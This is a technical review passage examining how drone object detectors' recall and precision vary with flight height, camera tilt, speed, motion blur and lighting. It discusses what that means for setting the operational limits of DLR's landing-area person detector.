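The flights don't contradict DLR's limits, but they are equally compatible with a range of others, so new flights would be needed to find out whether the limits are in the right place. The planned tests outside the limits were mostly far outside them: an altitude of 80 m (limit 50 m), a tilt of 45° (limit 10°) and a speed of 15 m/s (limit 10 m/s). Nobody planned a flight at 55 m or with a tilt of 15°, though a few such images may exist because a drone has to pass 55 m on its way to 80 m. The results would look much the same if the detector worked well up to 70 m or began to fail at 45 m. Inside the limits, the drone flew only at 5 m/s and at altitudes of 20, 30 and 40 m, so the top speed of 10 m/s is also untested.

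The precision of 0.96 is also specific to this airfield. Concrete is a plain background, and a threshold that works there may produce many more false alarms over grass, trees or parked cars. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested this on HERIDAL. They set the detector's threshold to give a chosen number of false alarms per image at one location, and it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many at new locations. They also report that Manzini and Murphy used a detector with a recall of 84% on HERIDAL to search for a missing hiker. The detector processed 18,759 video frames without producing a useful lead, and it missed members of the search team.

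### Flights that report each height

Venkat and Anjali also reported results for each height, which DLR's article doesn't. A pilot flew a drone over a trail with its camera pointing down, while a person in red walked along the trail on bright gravel. The detector was YOLO11n, a small network from the same family as DLR's, which they had also trained on HERIDAL. They gave it the 3840-pixel-wide video frames in three ways: shrunk to 640 pixels, shrunk to 1280 pixels, and cut into tiles at full resolution.

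The flight tests used a more lenient measure than recall, counting a success whenever the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring detections in the frame, however low the score. An aircraft could not use this rule to avoid people when landing, because it would treat all 16 detections as people and never land.

| Height | Frames checked | Shrunk to 640 pixels | Shrunk to 1280 pixels | Full-resolution tiles |
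|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117.5 m | 109 | 1.8% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 89.2 m | 8 | 37.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 60.3 m | 26 | 23.1% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| 9.3 m | 52 | 69.2% | 17.3% | 3.8% |

The tiles gave the best result at 117 m but almost never found the walker at 9 m, where he fills a large part of a tile and looks nothing like the small figures in HERIDAL. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels had the opposite effect. This is direct evidence that a lower height limit can be as necessary as an upper one, and that both depend on how the software prepares the image. The same drone and network would need one ODD for tiles and another for shrunken frames. Venkat and Anjali suggest using the measured height to choose how to prepare each frame, but have not tested this yet. At 9.3 m, a version of the network trained only on everyday photographs did best, with 88.5%, but from 60 m upwards it found the walker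 at most 18% of the time.

Size in pixels doesn't fully explain the success rates in the table. A walker at 117.5 m in a frame shrunk to a third appears about as large as one at 60.3 m in a frame shrunk to a sixth. Yet the success rate was 89% in the first case and 23% in the second, so something else must have differed between the two heights, perhaps the background or the light. With only one walker and one site, differences between heights may come from differences between stretches of trail. DLR's plan is stronger here because the drone followed the same route every time.

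Clothing mattered at least as much as height. On a second day, Venkat and Anjali filmed a person who stayed still in ordinary clothes, lying in the open at 117 m, sitting by a tree at 90 m and half hidden under branches at 60 m. YOLO11n had this person among its top 16 in at most 7.5% of frames at each height. When the person wore a bright vest, YOLO11n's best results were 100% at 90 m and 95% at 60 m. The groups are small, some with only a handful of frames, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A monitor that checks only height, speed and tilt would not detect the difference in clothing.

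The mountain flights by Dumenčić and colleagues show that recall can decline gradually as resolution gets coarser. Before the July collapse above 6 cm per pixel, recall fell to about 90% between 2.5 and 3.5 cm, and to between 70% and 80% from 3.5 to 5.5 cm. An engineer who requires 85% recall would set the limit at 3.5 cm, and one who accepts 60% would set it at 6 cm. When the decline is this gradual, the height limit depends on the recall that the task requires, which DLR's declaration of its ODD does not specify.

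Their October flights also show a problem with hand-drawn boxes. The camera on one flight was so poor that annotators could hardly find anyone in its images. Anyone they overlook gets no box and never counts as a miss, so recall can look better than it is in the worst images. Judging by the cameras' specifications, this flight supplied nearly all of the October images above 2.5 cm per pixel, where recall was 80% in one band and 37% in the next. DLR's mannequins stood in known places, so it is possible to check whether any were overlooked at 80 m. Venkat and Anjali marked the motionless person once in each clip and used software to carry the mark from frame to frame, so they could count the person even in frames where nobody would have noticed one.

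*Comparison of Object Detection Algorithms Using Video and Thermal Images* (2021) is an early example of testing vehicle detection one combination of conditions at a time. It reports precision and recall for each combination of five heights, from 15 to 122 m, and three viewing directions relative to the road (15 in total). In one direction, recall from ordinary colour video stayed between about 0.83 and 0.95 across the heights. A car is several times as long as a person is wide and still covers many pixels at heights where a person covers very few, so a height limit for detecting people is a poor guide to the limit for cars.

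Other flight tests vary the conditions without measuring detection in each. In *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026), Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues flew a small drone over a university campus at 15 to 30 m, with camera tilts from 0° to 55°. They report near-total reliability between 16 and 25 m, but their flight log lists only the height, camera angle, images processed per second and a remark such as "Proximal Target Separation". They rate 25 m with a tilt of about 40° as the best combination, at 48.5 images per second, but that figure measures the speed of the video link and the computer, not detection accuracy. On a public test set, the same detector had a recall of 0.41.

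For *E3-UAV*, Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made over a hundred flights to find the height, speed and image size that complete a detection task with the least energy. A drone can make up for a smaller, less accurate detection network by flying lower or slower, but it then needs more energy to cover the same area, possibly more than the smaller network saves. Their recommended settings used up to 27% less energy than neighbouring settings when searching for people, and up to 17% less for cars, while still meeting the detection requirement. Setting a height limit lower than necessary therefore wastes battery energy, which is another reason to measure where detection begins to fail.

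## Image collections that record height and camera angle

Test flights are a slow way to find the conditions in which a detector begins to fail, and each flight covers only one place. DLR's twelve flights produced 587 labelled images of a single airfield. Several research groups have published much larger collections of drone images, some of which include the drone's height and camera angle for each image.

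Height and camera-angle tags let researchers score a detector separately for each condition. They run the detector on all the test images, group the images by tag (for example, those taken from 60 m with the camera pointing down), and compute AP or recall for each group. This requires no new flights, and researchers who use the same images get comparable scores.

However, the groups may differ in more than the tag. Suppose a detector finds 80% of cars on open roads and 40% of cars in crowded car parks at every height. If three-quarters of the cars in the 30 m images are in car parks, but a quarter of those in the 100 m images are, recall is 50% at 30 m and 70% at 100 m. Flying higher seems to help, although height makes no difference. Statisticians call the type of place a confounder in this example.

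### From the ground to the air

Detectors generally do much worse on aerial images than on photographs taken from the ground. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of a decade of research, gives two examples. Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, has a 50% lower AP50 on VisDrone than on two standard collections of everyday photographs. The VisDrone images were taken by drones at heights of 30 to 100 m. The related Faster R-CNN scores 30% lower on TinyPersons, where most people are 2 to 32 pixels in size.

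The drop is similar for vehicles. Du, Qi and colleagues (2018) report in *The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Benchmark* that the detector R-FCN had an AP of 34 on their drone images, compared with 70 on the hard part of KITTI, a collection filmed from a car. They had trained R-FCN on drone images, so the low score can't come only from unfamiliarity with the view from above. The vehicles in the drone images were often tiny, and there were about twice as many per image as in KITTI.

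Comparing a car's camera with a drone's does not show the height at which accuracy falls. Du and colleagues therefore also tagged their videos by height band (10 to 30 m, 30 to 70 m and above 70 m) and by the view of the vehicles (along the road, from the side or from above). The four detectors they tested did better at low heights and in side views. The detectors also did better at night than in daylight, which Du and colleagues attributed to the daytime images having more vehicles and more cluttered backgrounds. Differences in traffic could also explain some of the difference between height bands. The detection test set had only 20 videos, or about two for each combination of height band and view.

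### Height and tilt in CODrone

Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise*, chose the heights and camera angles for their collection, CODrone, in advance. They flew a small drone over five cities at 30, 60 and 100 m, with the camera either pointing straight down or tilted 60° from that position. (They measure angles from the horizon, so they list these as 90° and 30°.) CODrone has 10,004 images, each 3840 pixels wide, with between 1,048 and 2,269 for each of the six combinations of height and angle. The images contain more than 440,000 labelled objects in 12 categories, and about half of the objects are cars. Each object is marked with a rectangle rotated to line up with it.

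They trained 22 detectors on half of the images, with all six viewpoints mixed together, and tested them on 30%. These are the AP50 scores of three detectors and the average over all 22:

| Detector | Tilt | 30 m | 60 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated Faster R-CNN | 0° | 39.8 | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| Rotated Faster R-CNN | 60° | 39.1 | 39.6 | 32.7 |
| Rotated ATSS | 0° | 40.2 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| Rotated ATSS | 60° | 40.2 | 40.4 | 34.7 |
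| LSKNet | 0° | 55.7 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| LSKNet | 60° | 43.9 | 43.9 | 38.6 |
| Average of 22 | 0° | 43.3 | 45.7 | 44.3 |
| Average of 22 | 60° | 39.1 | 38.8 | 32.6 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally falls as height increases for all models, particularly under the stricter AP75. With the camera tilted, all 22 detectors have a lower AP50 at 100 m than at 30 m. Nearly all of the loss occurs above 60 m. Between 30 and 60 m, 19 of the 22 change by less than 2 points, while between 60 and 100 m all 22 lose 5 to 8 points.

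Ye and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy declines with height is wrong for most of the detectors when the camera points straight down. From 30 to 100 m, AP50 rises for 14 of the 22 detectors and AP75 rises for 19. Rotated ATSS gains 9 points in AP50 and almost 10 in AP75. Ye and colleagues cite Rotated Faster R-CNN and Rotated RetinaNet as examples of the decline, but both decline only when the camera is tilted and improve when it points straight down.

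The effect of camera tilt therefore depends on height. On average, tilting the camera lowers accuracy by 4 points at 30 m, 7 at 60 m and 12 at 100 m. This dependence is stronger for some detectors than for others. From 30 to 100 m, Rotated Faster R-CNN gains 4.8 points with the camera pointing straight down and loses 6.4 with it tilted, a difference of 11.2. For LSKNet, the most accurate of the 22 detectors overall, the difference is less than 1 point, because it loses 4 to 5 points in both views. One detector, H2RBox, loses slightly more with the camera pointing straight down than with it tilted.

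Much of the interaction between height and tilt may come from distance. At a tilt of 60°, the slant distance at the centre of the picture is twice the height, which gives 60, 120 and 200 m for heights of 30, 60 and 100 m. With the camera pointing down, it never exceeds 100 m. Accuracy drops sharply only in the viewpoint with a distance of 200 m, which would fit a detector that works well up to about 120 m and then begins to fail.

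But distance can't explain the whole difference. The centre of the picture is 60 m away both when the camera points straight down from 60 m and when it is tilted 60° from vertical at 30 m, but the detectors average 45.7 in the first case and 39.1 in the second. In a tilted picture, the upper part is farther away than the centre, and objects hide one another more. Ye and colleagues also note that the correct rotation of a bounding box is harder to determine when an object is seen at a slant. Some of the lost points may therefore come from wrongly rotated boxes around objects that the detector found, an error that would matter little when an aircraft is checking a landing pad for people.

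Many detectors do better looking down from 60 m than from 30 m, but Ye and colleagues do not discuss why. One possible reason is that large objects seen from 30 m don't fit in the patches that the team cut from the images for training. Such patches are often about 1,000 pixels wide. With a lens that covers 60° from left to right, a 12 m bus would be about 1,300 pixels long from 30 m and 400 from 100 m.

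An ODD can handle this interaction by making the height limit depend on tilt. An operator satisfied with Rotated Faster R-CNN's accuracy at 60 m with the camera pointing down could also accept 100 m, but only with the camera pointing down. A single height limit for both views would be too low for one or too high for the other. EASA wants developers to state this kind of dependency between parameters. In an ODD as narrow as DLR's, which limits tilt to 10°, the interaction probably matters little, because that tilt lengthens the slant distance at the image centre by only about 2%.

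### What else differs between the images

Differences between scenes could explain some of the pattern in CODrone. Ye and colleagues photographed streets, parks, docks and villages by day and night. They show examples of one scene from several heights but do not report scores for matched scenes. They also do not say how the night images, 39% of the total, are divided among viewpoints. If the images taken straight down from 30 m included a larger share of night scenes than those from 60 m, this alone could make accuracy seem to rise with height.

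The viewpoints also differ in how many training images they have. The one with the most (60 m, looking down) has the highest average score, and the one with the fewest (100 m, tilted) has the lowest. More training images from a viewpoint should improve detection there, but this doesn't fully explain the scores. The detectors score much higher looking down from 100 m than tilted at 60 m, even though the 100 m viewpoint has about a quarter fewer images.

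Rare objects can also affect the scores. Benchmarks like this usually compute AP for each category and average the results, so a category with few objects counts as much as cars. The CODrone test set has 151 pedestrian bridges and 152 ships, or about 25 of each per viewpoint. If Ye and colleagues averaged in the usual way, a 30-point change in the bridge score would shift the overall score by 2.5 points, about as much as the average detector gains between 30 and 60 m with the camera pointing down.

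The agreement among the 22 detectors is weaker evidence than it appears, because they were all trained on the same images and evaluated on the same test set. A confounder in the images would affect them all in much the same way. Nineteen of them also share a backbone, ResNet-50, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Repeating the comparison on a second collection with the same six viewpoints would give stronger evidence than testing another 22 detectors on this one.

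The effect of the scene can be larger than that of height. Chen, Bin and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions*, present ATR-UMOD, a collection of 13,353 pairs of colour and infrared images of vehicles, taken from 80 to 300 m. Each pair has tags for height, camera angle, time, weather, light and type of place. They tested four detectors that combine the two images of a pair, and between the following conditions the AP50 of these detectors dropped by:

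| From | To | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 m | Above 120 m | 12 to 17 |
| Camera angle 0° to 30° | 30° to 75° | 3 to 8 |
| Afternoon | Night | 22 to 27 |
| Cloudy | Foggy | 26 to 39 |
| Road | Factory | 32 to 39 |

Each of the four detectors loses more than twice as many points when the scene changes from roads to factories as when the height rises above 120 m. So if the lower and higher images show even a modestly different mix of places, that could explain a good part of the apparent effect of height. The figures for camera angle are harder to use, because Chen and colleagues don't say whether 0° is straight down or horizontal.

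A height tag is also of little use without a zoom tag, because a pilot who climbs and zooms in can keep an object the same size in the picture. Shukla, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *WildBox*, present drone videos of elephants, zebras and other savanna animals in which digital zoom, viewpoint and group size vary. They cut the videos into clips with roughly constant viewpoint and zoom, but anyone comparing clips from different heights would still have to account for differences in zoom.

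Tags can also be missing. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* reports that 3,172 images in SeaDronesSee, a collection of drone images of swimmers and boats, have no recorded altitude. Their altitude is listed as 0, so anyone who relies on the tags would count them as taken at sea level. Most were taken above 200 m, judging by the size of boats that also appear in tagged images. Such an estimate is useful for sorting images, but it can't separate the effect of height from that of size, because it derives the height from the size.

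### The same people from many positions

Shen and colleagues avoided many of these problems in *Archangel* by keeping the scene the same and moving only the drone. It circled a group of people 52 times, at heights from 15 to 50 m and radii from 20 to 50 m, both in steps of 5 m. The people stood, knelt or lay on their fronts. The team changed the camera tilt between flights, using 22.5°, 45° or 67.5° to keep everyone in view.

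A grid of heights and radii can separate the effect of distance from the effect of viewing angle. At a height of 50 m and a radius of 20 m, the drone is 54 m from the people and sees them from steeply above, 22° from vertical. At a height of 15 m and a radius of 50 m, it is 52 m away but sees them from the side, 73° from vertical. Because the distances are nearly equal, a difference in accuracy between the two circles would have to come from the viewing angle or the background behind the people.

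Shen and colleagues map AP50 over this grid for YOLOv5n6, a detector small enough to run on a small drone's computer. After training only on everyday photographs, it did fairly well at low heights and failed at high ones. Training on mannequin images then improved detection at long range and worsened it at close range, as described earlier. With a balanced mix of mannequin and computer-generated images, overall AP50 was about 30 points higher than at the start, but the detector was still weakest at large heights and large radii.

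Every version of the grid used the same people, positions and camera, so the boundary between good and bad positions moved only because the training changed. A developer who retrains a detector therefore has to measure its height limits again, even if nothing else about the aircraft has changed.

Pose also made a large difference. The detectors trained on everyday photographs were far better at finding standing people than people lying down. Shen and colleagues point out that about 85% of the people in those photographs are standing. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, because a person lying down covers more pixels than a standing one when the camera looks steeply down. In another experiment that supports this, removing the lying figures from the computer-generated training images drastically reduced accuracy for lying people, while removing the standing or kneeling figures had no obvious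 effect on accuracy for those poses. Even with the extra training, accuracy for kneeling people improved surprisingly little at large heights and radii, and Shen and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

All the mannequins in DLR's tests were standing. Someone who has collapsed on a landing pad may be much harder for a detector to find from the same height, unless its training images included people lying down. A height limit should therefore be based on tests with the pose that is hardest for the detector, or at least with all the poses it is likely to encounter.

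False alarms can depend on height too. The detectors trained on everyday photographs did worse on the mannequin images than on the images of real people. Shen and colleagues attribute this to traffic cones and ground markers at the site, which from high up the detectors easily mistook for people. An airfield may well have similar objects.

Shen and colleagues argue that developers can apply the results to another camera by calculating how large people would appear in its images. This is reasonable for a first estimate, but in Venkat and Anjali's flights, a walker about the same size in pixels was easy to find from one height and hard to find from another. The results also come from one group of people at one site, so they are more useful for comparing positions than for predicting accuracy elsewhere.

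### Simulated heights

In a simulator, researchers can place cameras at many heights above the same scene at the same moment. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *TDBench*, using the road traffic simulator CARLA with cameras at heights from 5 to 150 m. Accuracy was highest at 5 m for bicycles and motorcycles, at 10 m for cars, and at 15 m for trucks and buses, and generally declined above these heights. They believe the best height is greater for large vehicles because these extend beyond the picture when the camera is low. The best height for bicycles and motorcycles may be below 5 m, the lowest height tested.

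The tested systems were vision-language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which answer questions about an image in words. They had to choose from a set of answers to say whether a certain object was in the image, and an answer counted only if the model got it right in all four orientations of the image. A detector, by contrast, has to draw a box around every object, and most detectors process images larger than the 512 by 512 pixels used here. The heights that worked best in the test are therefore of little use for setting a detector's limits. The finding that the best height increases with the size of the object is more likely to apply to detectors, because they also have trouble with objects that are cut off or tiny.

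Hou and colleagues also enlarged small objects by cropping the image around them. GPT-4o did best when the object filled 0.8% of the cropped image, and open-source models did best when it filled 2 to 4%. Above 6%, accuracy fell for every model even though the object was complete, so cut-off edges are not the only reason a model can do worse with a larger object. Hou and colleagues suggest that the cropped images had too little detail and showed too little of the surroundings.

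Simulations had already produced a best height for a detector some years earlier. Meera, Popović and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacle-aware Adaptive Informative Path Planning for UAV-based Target Search*, ran the detector YOLO on simulated images of one person from heights of up to 25 m. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

The score was highest at around 10 m and fell considerably above about 20 m. Meera and colleagues used this curve to plan the path of a search drone. They approximated it by a bell curve and multiplied it by the value of the ground in view, so that the planner scored a view from height h in proportion to

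value of the ground in view · exp(−½ · ((h − 10) / 7)²)

According to the bell curve, a patch of ground is worth only 36% as much from 20 m as from 10 m, but a camera pointing down sees four times as much ground from 20 m. If all the ground were equally worth searching, the best compromise would be about 16 m, well above the height at which the detector works best. This trade-off suits a search, where the drone can return for a closer look, but not a landing, where missing even one person may be unacceptable.

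In these simulations YOLO already performed poorly at 20 m, the altitude where DLR's ODD begins, but the two systems use different detectors, cameras and training images.

### From scores to a limit

Image collections tagged with height and camera angle are most useful for choosing which combinations of the two to test in flight. CODrone's results suggest testing the greatest height with the camera tilted, because a detector that passes at 100 m with the camera pointing straight down may fail at the same height with a tilt of 60°. But CODrone has no images taken between 60 and 100 m, so its scores can't show where in that range accuracy begins to fall.

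The gap between CODrone's two camera angles is even wider, and both DLR's 10° limit and its 45° test flights fall within it. Ye and colleagues skipped the angles in between because they expect those images to look much like images taken at one of the two angles, but they did not test this. Even if they are right, a developer would need to know the tilt at which images stop resembling the view from above.

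Wide bands cause a similar problem, because an average can hide a sharp drop in recall. In the July flights by Dumenčić and colleagues, recall was 70%, 62% and 14% in three neighbouring bands between 5.0 and 6.5 cm per pixel. If each band had contained the same number of people, merging them would have given a recall of 49%, which is too low for the first two bands and far too high for the third. The upper height band in ATR-UMOD extends from 120 to 300 m and could easily contain such a drop. Below 2.5 cm per pixel, recall stayed between 95% and 98%, so flying lower for more detail would have gained almost nothing.

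An image collection can be used to test a detector only at the heights it covers. Nguyen and colleagues list HERIDAL, one of the two sources of DLR's training images, with heights of 40 to 65 m. If that is right, any training images from the lower part of DLR's range, 20 to 40 m, must have come from DLR's own earlier flights. Nguyen and colleagues also mention that researchers later added tags for height, viewing angle and weather to VisDrone, so older collections can become useful for these tests too.

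The images may also be clearer than those a drone gets in flight. Ye and colleagues flew at 10 to 15 m/s and manually removed frames with noticeable motion blur. Their scores therefore measure how well the detectors work on clear images, but not how often a drone at that speed would capture one.

A landing aircraft needs to know its detector's recall for people at its own threshold. The CODrone scores cover 12 categories of object, and an AP50 of 45 does not mean that a detector finds 45% of the people. Anyone can calculate that recall for their own detector at each viewpoint, because Ye and colleagues have published the test labels and put the height and camera angle in each file name. The test set contains 24,685 labelled people, or about 4,000 per viewpoint, compared with 684 labelled objects in all of DLR's flights. A developer could use it to find the viewpoints where recall drops below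 what the task requires, and then fly at heights and tilts between those in the test set to locate the limit.

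## Tests of speed and motion blur

Evidence on speed is less direct than evidence on height and tilt. The ideal experiment would be to fly one route at several speeds, change nothing else, and score the detector each time. DLR's two flights at 15 m/s could have been part of such an experiment, but their results are pooled with the rest. Image collections don't provide this evidence either. The CODrone team, for example, removed frames with noticeable motion blur.

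### Flights at different speeds

In *Optimal Flight Speed and Height Parameters for Computer Vision Detection*, Lanča, Mališa and colleagues (2025) photographed 100 painted cardboard squares, 50 cm on each side, from heights of 9 to 101 m at speeds up to 10.7 m/s. They used 1,166 images to train and validate two detectors, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, and tested them on another 3,302. Both detectors had an average precision (AP) of 0.85, and AP fell for both as speed or ground sample distance (GSD) increased.

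To describe the decline with a formula, they scored each result. A correct detection scored its confidence, a false alarm scored minus its confidence, and a missed target scored −1. They then fitted a curve for each detector, with speed v in m/s and GSD in cm per pixel:

score = a + b·v + c·GSD + d·v² + e·v·GSD + f·GSD²

With their published coefficients, the formulas give these average scores:

| Detector | GSD | 0 m/s | 5 m/s | 10 m/s |
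|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 1 cm | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| YOLOv8 | 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.47 |
| YOLOv11 | 1 cm | 0.83 | 0.56 | −0.20 |
| YOLOv11 | 2 cm | 0.51 | 0.41 | −0.19 |

If every correct detection had a confidence of 0.8 and there were no false alarms, a score of 0.77 would mean the detector found 98% of the targets, and a score of 0.06 would mean it found 59%.

Both detectors do much worse at 10 m/s than at 5 m/s, but in the fits, height changes the effect of speed in opposite directions for the two detectors. Forward motion smears fewer pixels when each pixel covers more ground, so speed should matter less at 2 cm per pixel than at 1 cm. This holds for YOLOv11, whose score falls by 0.70 between 0 and 10 m/s at 2 cm and by 1.03 at 1 cm. YOLOv8's score instead falls more at 2 cm (1.02) than at 1 cm (0.71). The two detectors had the same training set and the same test set, so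 these flights don't show whether a speed limit should rise with height.

Blur may not be the main reason for the decline. The cameras took pictures 4000 or 5280 pixels wide, and the software shrank them to 1280 for training. If it also shrank the test pictures, one with a GSD of 1 cm reached the detector at 3 to 4 cm per pixel. At 10 m/s and an exposure of 1/500 s, the smear would then be only about half a pixel. Either the exposures were much longer, which the formula doesn't account for because it has no term for exposure time, or the fast pictures differed in some other way. For instance, they may have come from different missions, over ground where objects were harder to detect.

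Lanča and colleagues recommend flying at about 5.4 m/s, with a GSD of 1.4 cm for YOLOv8 and 1.8 cm for YOLOv11. These values maximise the score multiplied by the area covered per second, but the score itself is then only about 0.5. This compromise, like the search planner by Meera and colleagues, suits a search but not a landing.

They also describe an earlier experiment with a camera on a four-wheeled platform that drove at up to 10 m/s. The exposure time stayed constant, and YOLOv5 detected objects less well as speed and blur increased. This experiment isolates the effect of speed better than the drone flights do, but it was done from the ground.

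For *Object Detection and Pattern of Life Analysis*, Faraj recorded eight and a half hours of drone video over 33 flights. The detector performed best below 30 m and 7 m/s, at camera angles from 25° to 65° (the range is the same whether measured from the vertical or the horizon). Because this result combines altitude, speed and camera angle, it doesn't show how much the speed limit contributes.

A small indoor test shows why each speed needs repeated flights. In *Drone navigation and license place detection for vehicle location in indoor spaces* (2023), a drone flew past a row of licence plates in a garage at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m/s, twice at each speed. The results were worst at the slowest speed, but speed is unlikely to be the cause, because results can vary greatly between flights by chance. In another test in the same garage, with the door closed to darken it, recall was 23% on one flight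 and 92% on the next.

### Blur added to sharp images

Adding blur with software removes these problems, because the people, the background and the light stay the same. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, did this with HERIDAL and with SARD, a collection of drone video frames in which actors play injured or lost people. They smeared each image along a straight line in a random direction and tested three detectors. Each detector kept the confidence threshold that had worked best on sharp images, as it would in flight. This is the recall they measured:

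| Images | Blur length | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARD | none | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| SARD | 6 pixels | 77.2% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| SARD | 11 pixels | 56.7% | 48.9% | 61.3% |
| SARD | 16 pixels | 39.8% | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| HERIDAL | none | 74.5% | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| HERIDAL | 36 pixels | 1.5% | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| HERIDAL | 68 pixels | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| HERIDAL | 100 pixels | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

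On SARD, recall fell by about 2 percentage points for each of the first 6 pixels of blur, and by about 4 to 6 points for each of the next 5. One pixel of blur therefore probably has little effect on the detection of people of this size, although no test here measured it.

Lowering the confidence threshold would recover some of the people counted as missed in the table, but it would also cause more false alarms. With 16 pixels of blur, YOLOv11 has a recall of 47.8% but an AP50 of 0.63. AP can't be higher than the share of people the detector finds at its lowest threshold, so YOLOv11 must have put boxes on at least about 63% of them, many with a confidence too low to count towards the recall figure.

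The collapse on HERIDAL is weak evidence about the effect of flying height, because Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the blur to image width and HERIDAL's images are more than six times as wide as SARD's. In both datasets, most people's bounding boxes have the same area as a square with sides of 32 to 96 pixels, so even the mildest blur on HERIDAL is about as long as the smaller people are wide.

It is unclear whether detection depends on the length of the blur in pixels or on its length relative to the person's size. For a person who fills 32 to 96 pixels, a 6-pixel blur is 6% to 18% of the person's size. If relative length matters, a blur of 1 or 2 pixels would impair detection as much for a person 11 pixels wide, which is how wide people appear to the example camera from 50 m. Comparing recall for small and large people in SARD at the same blur length would help answer this, and the results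 by size are public.

Lanča and colleagues cite a study in which light blur improved detection and sharpening lightly blurred images could make it worse. Sharpening heavily blurred images did help, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DREB-Net* that the networks that do this well are usually too slow for a drone's computer.

Blur simulated as a straight smear is simpler than the blur in a real flight. *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* simulates movement along and around all three axes, but its network outlines crops and weeds rather than detecting objects.

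None of these tests isolates the effect of a rolling shutter, which records the rows of an image one after another. If recording the full image takes 20 ms, a drone at 10 m/s moves 20 cm between the first row and the last. From 20 m, that distorts the example camera's picture by 11 pixels overall, but by only about a third of a pixel across a person 28 pixels tall. Vibration could cause more distortion, because it can shift neighbouring rows in opposite directions.

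### The same speed in different light

A monitor cannot predict blur well from speed alone because the exposure time changes with the light. At 10 m/s and a height of 20 m, the example camera has about half a pixel of blur at 1/1000 s, a typical exposure in bright sun. At 1/60 s, which an automatic camera might choose at dusk, it has 9 pixels. That would fall between two blur levels in the SARD test, a weaker one that left recall at nearly 80% and a stronger one that reduced it to between 49% and 61%.

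Shortening the exposure reduces blur but lets in less light, and the detector may lose more than it gains. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated images with a third of the light, recall on SARD fell to 42% for Faster R-CNN, 26% for RT-DETR and 18% for YOLOv11. For the last two, recall was lower than with 16 pixels of blur, and RT-DETR detected nobody on HERIDAL. *DAC-SDC Low Power Object Detection Challenge for UAV Applications* (2018) also reports that accuracy in a drone contest rose almost linearly with image brightness, although the bright and dark images may have differed in other ways.

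The simulation made the images darker, noisier and bluer together, so it can't show how well a detector would perform on the bright but grainy images a camera produces when it raises its sensitivity. Until someone tests this, an ODD that caps the exposure time should also limit the sensitivity or set a minimum for the ambient light.

### When speed makes no difference

Torens and colleagues based their 10 m/s limit on test images that looked clear. These images are good evidence for the limit in the light, exposure time and height of those tests, provided that images that look clear to an engineer are also clear enough for the detector. They don't show that images will be clear on a darker day or from a lower height.

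E3-UAV, a study of energy use by Suo and colleagues, instead treats detection as independent of speed, as long as the detector processes images at a rate proportional to the speed. In their proof, a drone flies a route at 5 m/s and processes one image a second. At 10 m/s it takes half as long, so it photographs the same places if it processes two images a second. The images, and therefore the detections, are the same at both speeds.

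The argument holds if blur is negligible, nothing on the ground moves, the camera doesn't lean further at the higher speed, and the computer can keep up. Negligible blur is a reasonable assumption at the recommended heights. The camera covers a strip 1.6 times as wide as the drone is high. If the software scales this width to the 1024 pixels of the largest network, each pixel covers about 8 cm from 50 m and 16 cm from 100 m. At 10 m/s, one pixel of blur would require an exposure of about 1/125 s from 50 m and 1/60 s from 100 m, both long for daylight. From 20 m, an exposure of 1/320 s would cause the same blur, so the assumption is riskier there.

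Their measurements don't test the assumption, because they kept the image rate the same when they changed the speed:

| Target and height | Speed | Images per second | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 100 m | 10 m/s | 0.086 | 93.3% |
| Cars, 100 m | 8 m/s | 0.086 | 97.8% |
| Cars, 100 m | 10 m/s | 1.749 | 100% |
| People, 50 m | 10 m/s | 1.332 | 61.5% |
| People, 50 m | 8 m/s | 1.332 | 62.5% |
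| People, 50 m | 10 m/s | 1.749 | 61.7% |
| People, 40 m | 10 m/s | 1.332 | 74.5% |

At 8 m/s, the detector had 25% more images of each stretch of ground, which could explain the small gains even if blur had no effect. The percentages for cars are consistent with a total of 45 cars, in which case the two speeds differ by two cars. Height affected the detection of people far more than speed did. Flying 20% lower raised the share of people detected by 13 percentage points, while flying 20% slower raised it by one point.

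### Images per object and time to react

The table also shows the effect of image rate alone. Suo and colleagues count an object as found if the detector identifies it correctly in at least one image. At 10 m/s and 0.086 images a second, the drone travels 116 m between images, and processing images 20 times as often found the cars missed at that rate. For people, raising the rate by about 30% made almost no difference, perhaps because the people the detector missed were too small in every image.

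The onboard computer's processing rate therefore also limits how fast the drone can fly. The largest network in the study could process 1.75 images a second. If a task needs one image a second at 5 m/s, a drone using this network can fly at up to 8.7 m/s and still process enough images of each place. The interval between pictures matters too. Lanča and colleagues took a picture every 3 seconds. If each picture covers 12.5 m of ground in the direction of flight, flying faster than about 4.2 m/s leaves gaps between them, however sharp they are.

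The aircraft also keeps moving while the detector processes each image. At 1.75 images a second, a drone at 10 m/s flies 5.7 m between results, compared with 0.7 m at DLR's 15 images a second. None of these experiments varied the delay to measure its effect.

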